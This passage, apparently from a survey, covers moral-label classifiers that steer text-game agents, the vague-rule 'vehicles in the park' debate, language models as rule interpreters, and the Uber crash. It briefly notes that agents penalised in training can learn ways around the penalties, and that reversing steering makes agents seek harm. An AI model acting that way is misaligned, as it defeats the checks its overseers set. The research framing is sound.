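| Use of the labels | Source of the labels | Harm | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
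| None | none | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Ban above the cut-off | classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty proportional to the score | classifier | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Lower reward in training | classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Lower reward in training | true annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban | true annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The ban reduced harm by 39 per cent with the classifier and by 96 per cent with the true annotations. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent for the classifier, but its results do not support this.) The difference of 1.77 between the two agents measures the effect of label errors. A better classifier could not eliminate it entirely, because the agent with true annotations has access to each command's outcome in advance, while a classifier has to predict it.

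The raw score did worse than the cut-off, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' argument that rounding is harmful. This is probably because the classifier here is much noisier than their fire detectors. Suppose two harmless commands are equally valuable in the game but have scores of 0.10 and 0.30. Both are below the cut-off, so the ban affects neither. But a penalty proportional to the score lowers the second's value by 2 more than the first's. Because the agent picks commands with probability proportional to $e^{Q'}$, it then picks the first 7.4 times as often as the second.

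All these agents completed less than 4 per cent of the games, which helps to explain why avoiding harm hardly slowed them down. Getting further without breaching the labels would have been harder, since 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points along the experts' routes were labelled immoral, and in 24 of the 25 games the expert took at least one action labelled harmful.

### Harmful acts in harmless words

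In the circus game *Ballyhoo*, the player meets a blind guard and types "get glasses". The game rejects the command, and the annotation records an attempted theft. The player then types "go west" and enters a tent in a restricted area. Both actions count as harm, although neither "I get glasses." nor "I go west." sounds wrong by itself.

Going west is harmless in most rooms of most games. Since the classifier receives only the command, it gives "I go west." the same score everywhere. Whatever the cut-off, the agent must either never go west or be free to do so even when it is trespassing. Training the classifier longer on such sentences would not help, because its input leaves out the tent. One of Neufeld's Pac-Man agents had the same problem when its input left out the colours of the ghosts.

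A classifier trained on stories shows errors in both directions. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus misbehaves and Gallant behaves well. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, then used it to guide agents through three small text worlds. Crowdworkers described each action in a sentence, and the classifier scored how far the sentence fitted proper and improper behaviour. The table gives average scores:

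| Action | Proper | Improper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | correct |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | correct, but only just |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | false negative |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | false negative |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | false positive |
| Go west | 0.284 | 0.325 | false positive |

The wording of a description could also reverse its label. In one of the worlds, a superhero can get information about a robbery by beating an informant or by doing him a favour. Al Nahian and colleagues trained the same type of agent with three sets of descriptions of this same world. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the decent actions. With the third, the classifier mislabelled some actions, and the agent mixed decent and violent ones.

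The method for turning labels into rewards caused a further problem. Two of the agents multiplied the game's reward by a number based on the classifier's scores. In a simulated post office, helping a customer earns no points, so the reward for helping stayed at zero whatever the multiplier. This may be why these agents hardly ever helped. A third agent instead used the classifier to re-rank its possible actions. It helped much more often but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest score observed.

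### Adding the scene

A year after Jiminy Cricket, *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GALAD, an agent whose moral model receives the scene as well as the command. The model, Delphi, was trained on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements. With 11 billion parameters, it was too slow to run at every step of the game.

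They therefore used Delphi in advance, to train a model about a hundredth of its size that proposes commands to the agent. The small model learned from records of other games. Delphi rated each recorded command together with the last two descriptions on the screen, and training weighted the example in proportion to $1 - P(\text{bad})$. A command rated 90 per cent likely to be bad counted a tenth as much as one rated certainly harmless. The agent then learned to play for points, choosing from proposals that seldom included harmful commands.

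Ammanabrolu and colleagues counted every harmful act equally, whatever its severity. On this measure, GALAD scored 1.26, the classifier agent of Hendrycks and colleagues scored 1.48, and an agent without moral guidance scored 2.35. GALAD did 25 per cent less harm than the earlier classifier agent per percentage point of the game completed. It also completed slightly more of the game, 3.76 per cent compared with 3.39.

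When GALAD also had the true annotations, harm fell to 0.45. GALAD alone therefore achieved about 57 per cent of the reduction possible with true labels, and the older agent about 46 per cent. The scene probably helped, but GALAD also had a much larger moral model and more training data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from context.

### How true are the true annotations?

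How meaningful the 0.13 achieved with true annotations is depends on the quality of the annotations. Ammanabrolu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 210 labelled moments, each shown with the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81 per cent of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the annotation on whether the act was good or bad in 67 per cent of cases, and with the complete annotation, including who was affected and how severely, in only 24 per cent.

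Hendrycks and colleagues had reported far better agreement. When two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios, they always agreed on whether an event was good or bad and for whom, and they agreed on its severity 95 per cent of the time. But both worked from the same list of examples, so their agreement shows that trained people can apply the scheme consistently, not that others would accept the results.

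The scheme itself creates one source of disagreement, because it labels an act as bad if any aspect of it is bad, even if something else outweighs that aspect. Philosophers call such a judgement *pro tanto*. In the spy game *Border Zone*, the player escapes a pursuer by toppling a street vendor's cart, which knocks dozens of people down. The annotation records the damage but not whether the escape justified it. Breaking into a house also counts as bad, whatever the reason.

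These labels mark when the delivery robot's trespass rule is triggered, but never when its exception applies. A supervisor that applied the whole rule would also need labels for consent and emergencies.

The crowdworkers also disagreed with one another. Pairs of them agreed on good or bad 83 per cent of the time, but much of this agreement was due to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.30. A better classifier cannot remove this kind of disagreement, which also arises over the rule "No vehicles in the park". A designer can choose whose judgement counts, as in *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, where the agent learns personal values from a small amount of human feedback.

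### Steering by separate attributes

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, labels different kinds of wrongdoing separately. It contains 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes, and the player chooses from a list of actions instead of typing commands. The trespassing label is based on the question "Does the player enter a location or place without permission?" The label for physical harm includes fighting and killing, and other labels cover stealing, deception, spying and unfairness.

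Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a classifier for each attribute and used the classifiers to steer agents that had already learned to play for points. Each classifier was a version of ModernBERT, a small language model, and received both the scene and the proposed choice. The researchers trained the classifiers only on examples where crowdworkers had reached a consensus. They tested the system on ten games that were not in the classifiers' training data, using experts' annotations as the correct labels.

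At each step, the steered agent mixes two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attr}}(a), \qquad P_{\text{attr}}(a) = \frac{e^{-C(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-C(b)}}.$$

$P_{\text{RL}}$ comes from the original agent and favours choices that earn points. $C(a)$ is the classifier's raw score for choice $a$, so $P_{\text{attr}}$ favours the choices least likely to have the attribute. The classifier has no influence when $\alpha = 0$ and complete control when $\alpha = 1$.

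The classifiers missed few violations but raised many false alarms. Only about 100 choices involved trespassing, while almost 20,000 did not. The classifier found 97 per cent of the trespasses, but judging from its published scores, only about 7 per cent of its "trespass" labels were correct. The delivery robot's injury detector had the same problem with rare events. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because in these games they mainly make the agent more cautious.

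The table compares five attributes. Violations are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100, and each steered agent was trying to reduce only the attribute in its row:

| Attribute | Correct positive labels | Unsteered agent | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | True labels | Share of possible reduction at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 45% | 180 | 85 | 62 | 43 | 67% |
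| Deception | 29% | 142 | 79 | 65 | 34 | 54% |
| Killing | 11% | 162 | 101 | 50 | 30 | 71% |
| Trespassing | 7% | 197 | 93 | 83 | 44 | 31% |
| Unfairness | 1% | 172 | 100 | 90 | 23 | 13% |

An agent with $\alpha = 1$ takes no account of points, so without a useful classifier it would choose more or less at random. The last column therefore shows how much of the drop from 100 that true labels make possible the classifier achieved. (For physical harm at $\alpha = 1$, the paper also gives a figure of 91, but 62 fits better with its result of 75 at $\alpha = 0.8$.)

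Unfairness has the largest gap. Its classifier was right in only 67 per cent of cases, which the paper attributes to a shortage of examples. The definition probably contributes too, because deciding whether a character treated someone unfairly takes moral judgement, while deciding whether they killed someone usually does not. Trespassing depends on permission, which the scene may not mention. With only ten games, the reduction in trespassing was not statistically significant, and the unsteered agent's trespassing varied greatly from game to game.

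The killing classifier worked well even though only 11 per cent of its positive labels were correct. Steering compares the choices within a scene, so a classifier that gives every choice in a violent scene a high score can still help if it scores the actual killing highest.

### Points lost, and violations exchanged

Comparing choices has a drawback when all of them are harmless. Suppose the classifier gives three such choices a 0.7, 1.8 and 4.7 per cent chance of being a trespass. The formula turns these small differences into probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives half its weight to this ranking, even if only the third choice earns points.

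The effect on the score was large:

| Agent | Points, as a share of the maximum | All violations (random = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.7% | 162 |
| Older agent with a classifier in training | 27.7% | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |
| Random | 12.0% | 100 |

The older agent, from the original MACHIAVELLI study, scores only 7 per cent lower than the unsteered agent, while steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers the score by almost half for a slightly larger reduction in violations. One likely reason is that the older agent uses a cut-off, like the one in Jiminy Cricket, so its classifier does not interfere in scenes where every choice has a low score. It was also penalised during training and could learn ways around the penalties. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that steering lets an operator change the attribute or its weight without retraining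 the agent.

Reducing one attribute also affects the others. Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and stealing tended to rise and fall together, but deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction from killing and physical harm. The paper suggests that this happens because some scenes let the player lie instead of using violence. An agent steered away from killing may therefore deceive people more often. The method can combine attributes but gives them equal weight, so an operator cannot yet make it weigh killing more heavily than deception.

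The same classifiers can also steer an agent towards harm. Reversing the sign of the score made the older agent commit more violations. With $\alpha = 0.8$, its score for killing rose from 102 to 163, about the same as that of the agent with no moral training. Anyone who can change the steering settings can use an accurate label for harm to make an agent seek it out.

*Persona Dynamics* (2025) uses the *Jiminy Cricket* games for another kind of steering, in which a classifier for personality traits such as openness influences how agents play.

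### What an act's label depends on

Adding the scene solves only part of the problem with "go west". In MACHIAVELLI, each choice leads to one fixed next scene, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that the labels for a choice can be read from that scene. A classifier that filters choices therefore has to predict the consequences that the label reflects. The Pac-Man supervisor had the same problem at the power pellet. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it a fundamental advantage of reward penalties that they come after the consequences are known.

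A label can also depend on events long before the current scene. Suppose the circus owner in *Ballyhoo* had invited the player into the tent fifty turns earlier. "Go west" would then be harmless, although the description of the scene and the tent beyond it would be the same. GALAD's moral model receives only the last two descriptions, so its input would not include the invitation.

Modern language models can read the whole history of a game, but they do not always use it correctly. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 Infocom games for up to 500 steps, keeping the full history in the input. As the history grew beyond 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), models were sometimes wrong about where they had dropped an object, or treated an object as picked up when it was not. A labeller that made the same kind of mistake about an invitation would get the trespass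 label wrong, even with the relevant sentence in its input.

These models played far better than the agents of 2021. GPT-5 got through 38 per cent of the games' milestones without hints and 70 per cent with Infocom's official hint booklets. Phan and colleagues scored the models' harm using annotations from the Jiminy Cricket scheme, but did not use a classifier to restrain them. With hints, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 made almost equal progress, 60.4 and 61.4 per cent, but o3's harm score was 17.2 and Grok 4's was 31.4. Much of the harm was therefore avoidable, even for an agent that gets far into the games.

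## "No vehicles in the park": categories without a sharp boundary

A town council puts up a sign reading "No vehicles in the park" and fits the gate with a camera and a normative supervisor. At dusk a dark shape approaches, and the camera's classifier gives a 40 per cent chance that it is a car. A better camera, or a lamp, would show whether it is. The next morning, in full sun, someone arrives on a skateboard. However precisely the camera measures the board's length, wheels and speed, the supervisor still has no basis for applying or withholding the label "vehicle". The crowdworkers had the same difficulty with moral labels in text games, which they disagreed about even though they had all read the same scenes.

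*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Vehicle" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean anything that carries people or goods, or only things with a motor, and someone who chooses the second meaning still has to decide whether a child's battery-powered car counts.

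### Hart, Fuller and the truck on a pedestal

The by-law comes from a 1958 article by H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful cases. An ordinary car falls in the core of "vehicle", so an official can turn it away without any moral reasoning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in the penumbra, where the official has to make a choice because the meaning of the word doesn't settle the matter. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) Hart called this feature of language "open texture". However carefully a legislature defines its terms, a case that nobody foresaw will eventually arise.

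Lon Fuller, who taught law at Harvard, answered with a counterexample from the core. In his example, some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet Fuller thought it obvious that the by-law does not exclude it. As Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) explain in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, if the by-law exists to keep visitors safe, it excludes cars because they endanger people, which a truck on a pedestal does not. On this view, even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose, and they look easy only because everyone has already assumed a purpose.

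If Hart is right, the designer of a labelling function can use a car detector for most cases and refer the rest to a person. If Fuller is right, no detector can produce the label from the object alone, because the same truck breaks the rule when somebody drives it into the park but not when a crane lowers it onto a plinth there.

In the introduction to his 1983 collected essays, Hart conceded that whether the words of a rule settle a case is a different question from whether the law does. A rule's obvious or agreed purpose can decide a case that the words leave open, and can show that a word means something different in the rule than it does elsewhere. But he did not concede that relying on a rule's purpose means relying on morality, having pointed out in a review of Fuller's work that poisoning is also a purposive activity.

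The concession allows the truck in, but Hart keeps most of his core, since officials rarely need to discuss purposes before turning away a family car. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer also gives a practical argument for staying close to the text. He argues that officials who apply a rule's wording, even when it seems to give the wrong result, decide faster and more predictably than those who look for the best outcome each time, and may make fewer mistakes overall. That argument seems at least as strong for a machine that detects cars well but has little understanding of why people like quiet parks.

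### What people say about canoes and guide dogs

Hart and Fuller each relied on what seemed obvious to them. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) asked 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public about 25 items, from cars to crutches. Tobia randomly divided each group into three subgroups. One said whether each item was a vehicle, one applied a dictionary definition, and one worked from data on how newspapers use the word. To stop the last two from falling back on their own understanding of "vehicle", Tobia replaced it with an invented word, "ailac".

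Among those who relied on their own understanding, about 90 per cent called a golf cart a vehicle, and 8 per cent of the judges called crutches one. Judges, law students and the public each split roughly 50–50 on a canoe, so legal training doesn't reveal a boundary that other people miss. Tobia concludes that there may be no clear fact of the matter about whether "vehicle" includes a canoe.

Looking up "vehicle" doesn't help much either. Nearly every judge with the dictionary definition classed canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes as vehicles, while nearly every judge with the newspaper data said they were not. The definition was broad ("a means of carrying or transporting something"), but in newspapers the word mostly refers to cars.

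Turning such answers into yes-or-no labels also requires a cut-off. Tobia tried 50, 75 and 90 per cent without endorsing any of them. For the same answers, raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 per cent raised the estimated error rate of judges using the dictionary from 30 to 51 per cent.

Lee and Mouritsen, who defend the use of word-frequency data in law, object that the survey ignores the context in which a word appears. The objection is fair, since respondents judged whether a canoe is a vehicle, not whether a by-law bans it. Tobia accepts that context matters. For example, a ban on "any and all vehicles" might cover bicycles where a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" would not. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* avoids the yes-or-no question by showing people two objects and asking, for instance, which is the better example of a vehicle. That gives every object a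 score, but somebody still has to decide how high a score an object needs to count as a vehicle.

Struchiner and colleagues asked about rules instead of words. In one study, 200 volunteers each judged four cases under rules whose purposes they knew. The examples below come from a ban on shoes in the house, meant to keep the floor clean, and the percentages are estimates across all four rules:

| Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose | Example | Judged a violation |
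|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | dirty boots | 93% |
| yes | no | brand-new shoes | 62% |
| no | yes | muddy bare feet | 22% |
| no | no | clean bare feet | 4% |

A rule's text and its purpose both affect participants' answers, but the text has more effect. Hart can cite the 62 per cent who did not excuse the new shoes, and Fuller can cite the 38 per cent who did. The vehicle rule was the one exception to this pattern, because the researchers used a toy car as their example of a harmless vehicle and most participants did not think a toy car was a vehicle.

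Another of their studies shows that people can agree about what an object is and still disagree about whether it breaks a rule. In it, a restaurant owner bans dogs after one annoys the customers. Of the participants asked about a guide dog, 48 per cent said it broke the rule. These participants rated it 6.45 out of 7 on whether it was a dog, so even a perfect dog detector would not resolve the disagreement.

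The answers also depend on which other questions the questionnaire includes. In a study of 364 people, those who judged only the rule, or the rule and its text, gave harmless breaches of the text an average of 3.46 out of 7, and harmful acts outside the text 3.54. When the researchers also asked whether the person was morally to blame, the average for harmless breaches rose to 4.58, while the average for harmful acts outside the text hardly changed. Apparently people read the rule more literally when they can express their moral view separately. An operator who collects labels from annotators therefore influences those labels through the design of the form.

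### Language models as interpreters

Surveys are slow, and some officials have turned to language models instead. In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it asked ChatGPT about the books instead of reviewing each by hand. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained", reasoning that they have learned from a very wide range of everyday writing.

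*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that theory on 138 hypothetical insurance disputes, each of which about 30 people had already judged. The study put every dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. A few of the wordings would confuse a person too, but the verdicts still agreed in only a third of cases when the four most troublesome wordings were excluded.

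GPT-4 did best. With the plain yes-or-no question, its probabilities predicted the human majority in 83 per cent of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent. One dispute it got wrong involved a policy that covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. A sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17 per cent of people agreed.

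These models are old, and current ones may cope better with rewording, but their verdicts still change with context. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published standards for its models. The models judged 500 conversations against each rule alone and against the whole list. The verdict on the full list contradicted the separate verdicts in 40 to 80 per cent of conversations, compared with 10 to 30 per cent for lists of two rules. A model was nearly always more lenient about a rule when it appeared among others.

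Such a shift is not necessarily a mistake. Liao and colleagues point out that lawyers also read each provision in light of the ones around it. Lawyers, however, do so openly and have to give reasons. The study measures consistency rather than accuracy because the rules have no agreed correct answers.

Even a model that always matched the majority would lose information about how much people disagree. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that in earlier studies of text and purpose, models' verdicts correlated very highly with people's. But a single model's answers vary less than those of a comparable group of people. An operator who asked a model about the new shoes a hundred times might never learn that more than a third of people would have let them in.

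### "Counts as", relative to an institution

Logicians have a notation for the classification that the camera's images cannot settle. In the 1990s Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalized statements of the form "$A$ counts as $B$" relative to a particular institution $s$, writing them as $A \Rightarrow_s B$. A bicycle can then count as a vehicle for the highway authority but not for the parks department, without contradiction. The constitutive norms in Neufeld's supervisor, such as the one by which moving north counts as eating a ghost, are of the same kind.

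Davide Grossi and colleagues later analysed one kind of "counts as" as classification within a context. $A$ counts as $B$ in context $c$ if, in every situation compatible with $c$, whatever is $A$ is also $B$:

$$[c]\,(A \rightarrow B).$$

Suppose the council's rules make every self-propelled conveyance a vehicle. Cars are self-propelled everywhere, so they count as vehicles in the park. A classifier can learn from pictures which things are self-propelled, but those things count as vehicles because of the council's rules.

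Suppose the rules do not cover skateboards. In some situations compatible with the rules a skateboard counts as a vehicle, and in others it does not, so neither "a skateboard counts as a vehicle" nor "a skateboard counts as a non-vehicle" is true in this context. The formula therefore allows unsettled cases, which an ordinary labelling function cannot represent because it treats every proposition missing from its list as false.

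Robots need the same link between institutional words and physical things. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) describe an institution as a set of abstract roles, actions, artifacts and norms. A grounding connects it to a particular place by matching agents with roles, physical behaviours with institutional actions, and objects with artifacts. When children play football in a meadow, they ground the goalposts in two trees and the goalkeeper role in a child named Tom. Robots can use the same institution with a different grounding, in which a robot without legs "kicks" by pushing.

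A grounding is admissible if every agent with a duty can carry it out with the objects provided and each role has the right number of agents. These two tests rule out a goalkeeper that cannot block a ball, but little else, because they concern what the agents can do and not what the words mean. If the parks department grounds "vehicle" in cars and mopeds, the grounding can pass with or without bicycles. The children agree on which trees are the goalposts, and the formal framework leaves that agreement to its users.

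The choice matters more once an agent learns from it. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), the same three researchers used a grounding to reward a reinforcement learner. Their software checks whether the agent's behaviour so far has fulfilled a norm, violated it or done neither. "Neither" covers cases such as a customer who has not paid yet, so it doesn't help when it is unclear whether a word applies. The designer must fix the grounding before training starts, and the reading it contains determines the agent's rewards.

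### Keeping every reading

A supervisor could instead keep several readings and apply the rules under each of them. Philosophers of language call a related treatment of vague words supervaluation. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of admissible readings, each with its own labelling function $L_r$. In state $s$, an action is

- forbidden if the rules forbid it under $L_r(s)$ for every $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$;
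- permitted if they forbid it under none;
- unsettled otherwise.

Whether a bicycle is a vehicle depends on whether "vehicle" means anything that carries people or goods, anything on wheels that people ride, or anything with a motor. The council also forbids riding anything in the playground, and it allows bicycles on the lakeside path despite the ban on vehicles.

| Where the cyclist rides | Carries people or goods | Wheeled and ridden | Has a motor | Result |
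|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lakeside path | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Rose garden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | unsettled |

The word "vehicle" is equally unclear in all three places, but the uncertainty affects the verdict only in the rose garden. In the playground, someone can stop a bicycle without first deciding whether it is a vehicle.

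Judging each rule separately, with "unsure" as a third value, is simpler but can miss a violation that holds on every reading of a term. Liao and colleagues combine the verdicts using strong Kleene logic, in which the result for the whole list is "unsure" if no rule is clearly broken and at least one is unsure. Suppose a park allows only vehicles on its main drive and requires them to keep to walking pace there, and a skateboarder races down it. If a skateboard is a vehicle, the skateboarder is breaking the speed limit, and if it is not, the skateboarder should not be on the drive. The ride is forbidden on either reading, but the rule-by-rule method returns "unsure" for both rules and therefore for the whole list.

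The set of readings resembles the prediction sets on the taxiway, and a cautious supervisor could again allow only the actions permitted under every reading. A prediction set, however, has a known chance of containing the aircraft's true position, and a better camera can shrink it. There may be no true reading, in which case the set of readings has no coverage rate and more calibration images won't narrow it.

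Somebody also has to decide which readings are admissible. About 5 per cent of each of Tobia's groups said that a car is not a vehicle, perhaps through carelessness. If every respondent's view counted as a reading, even cars would be unsettled and the by-law would forbid almost nothing outright. A very short list, on the other hand, would make doubtful cases look settled. The method moves the vagueness from the word to the list of readings, which people can at least inspect.

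### When 0.4 is not a probability

Many datasets reduce several annotators' answers to one number. If four out of ten annotators call a bicycle a vehicle, the dataset records 0.4. The classifier at the gate produced the same number for the dark shape at dusk, so a supervisor that receives only the number has to treat the two cases alike.

| | Shape at dusk | Bicycle in full sun |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
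| What it measures | how often such shapes turn out to be cars | how many people use the word that way |
| After a closer look | 0 or 1 | still about 0.4 |
| If the gate admits ten of them | about four cars get in | ten vehicles get in, or none |

The last row matters most for counting violations. Four is the correct expected number of cars among ten shapes with independent errors, but an estimate of four violations for ten bicycles is wrong on every reading of the rule, because either all ten bicycles count as vehicles or none do.

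A probabilistic shield of the kind Yang and colleagues built would turn the number into chance behaviour. If the gate were otherwise equally inclined to open or stay shut, the shield would open it for a bicycle with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.375.$$

A cyclist might get in on Monday and find the gate closed on Tuesday, though nothing has changed. This randomness at least reduces the number of cars admitted when shapes are hard to identify at dusk, but with bicycles it means identical cases are treated differently for no reason anyone could give the cyclist.

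The figure of 0.4 can legitimately be used to forecast whether the next person asked will call a bicycle a vehicle, and it can be well calibrated for that purpose. It is a mistake to read it as the chance that the bicycle really is a vehicle, as if there were a hidden fact about it.

Averaging also fails to distinguish disagreement from carelessness. An average of 0.4 can come from four people who firmly say yes and six who firmly say no, or from ten people who are all guessing. Asking the same ten again a month later would separate the cases, since people mostly repeat firm views but not guesses. It is therefore worth storing each person's answers individually. These answers could also supply the set $\mathcal{R}$, since one annotator's answers across many objects amount to a reading of the word.

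### What to do in the rose garden

The gate must open or stay shut even when it is unsettled whether something counts as a vehicle. The simplest policy is to refuse every unsettled case, but in practice this adopts the broadest reading of "vehicle" without anyone having chosen it, even though it sounds neutral. It keeps out cyclists, and anyone with a pram or a wheelchair if some reading covers those too. As with the delivery robot's injury exception, restraint can also do harm. If the by-law lets in emergency vehicles, refusing unsettled cases keeps out a paramedic on a bicycle.

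Asking a person brings in judgement about purpose, which Fuller thought every case required. But it takes an attendant's time and creates a queue at the gate, two attendants may answer differently, and the answer may depend on how the system phrases the question. Asking a language model instead removes the queue but not the other problems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that it moves the power to settle a word's meaning from people who must justify themselves in public to the model's designers. A model would have given the Iowa librarians a yes or a no for the Bible, a classic borderline case, without explaining why it was borderline.

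The majority's view is easy to collect once and gives every cyclist the same answer. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in a Supreme Court hearing that polling a hundred ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning. That would work for a golf cart, but opinion on canoes is evenly split, so two polls of a hundred people would contradict each other about half the time. The majority's answer is also hard to revise once a dataset records it as the truth, because later systems learn it as a fact and the dataset doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

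The council could also pass a resolution that bicycles are not vehicles. This would treat everyone alike, tell them the rule in advance and give them somebody to complain to. But it takes time and needs a body with the power to do it. By Hart's argument, the council will also never finish, because new devices such as electric unicycles will raise the question again.

Courts and agencies have ways to manage this, such as deciding one narrow point at a time, issuing detailed regulations under a broad statute, or striking down a law too vague to follow. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts two legal techniques for rules that language models apply. One rewrites a rule until a panel of models agrees on how to apply it, and the other tells the models which method of interpretation to use. Both significantly reduced disagreement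 on 5,000 real conversations.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that rewriting a principle to make models agree treats disagreement as noise. When He and colleagues gave models a principle about the benefit of humanity, the models disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios, and reasonable people would disagree too. If rewriting makes the models converge, one view has prevailed and the record no longer shows that there was a choice. The objection is strong when software picks the new wording because it produces agreement, but much weaker when the council picks it knowing the alternatives, since the park must either admit a cyclist or not.

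These options work better together. The supervisor can apply a temporary default to unsettled cases, strict if a mistake would injure somebody and lenient if it would only cause annoyance, and keep a list of them for the council. Evaluating every reading keeps that list short by excluding the playground and the lakeside path. If the list records two hundred cyclists a week in the rose garden and one canoeist a year on the lake, the council can see that it should settle the rose garden question first.

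## Self-driving cars that misread the scene: three road cases

Self-driving cars on American roads have acted on wrong labels. Official documents cover three cases in detail: an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian along the street in 2023, and Waymo taxis that drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026.

None of these cars ran a deontic theorem prover or, as far as the documents show, kept its rules in a separate list, so the cases are poor evidence of how well a normative supervisor would do in traffic. They are useful for tracing where an error arose, because each car's response depended on how its software classified an object or event. The software can assign the wrong label, have no category for what is there, apply a bad rule to a correct label, or find the right label too late.

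### Uber in Tempe: five seconds of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide avenue in Tempe, Arizona, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The human operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

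The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other". To predict where an object would go, it combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and predicted that they would stay where they were.

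Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane throughout, but the logs contain these labels and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
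| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect several positions, it predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's path.

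The wrong labels and the lost history were separate faults. If the software had kept her earlier positions, they would have shown an object moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever its label. The software made matters worse by assuming that objects labelled "other" would not move, even though it had the least information about them. This resembles the closed-world assumption in the trespass example, where a fact that the robot could not establish counted as false.

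The lost history mattered because, by a rough calculation from the logged speeds, a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would still have prevented the crash. The car was then about 50 metres from the point of collision and needed about 42 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set. At 1.2 seconds, when the software finally placed her in the car's lane, only about 22 metres remained.

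### People who cross away from a crosswalk

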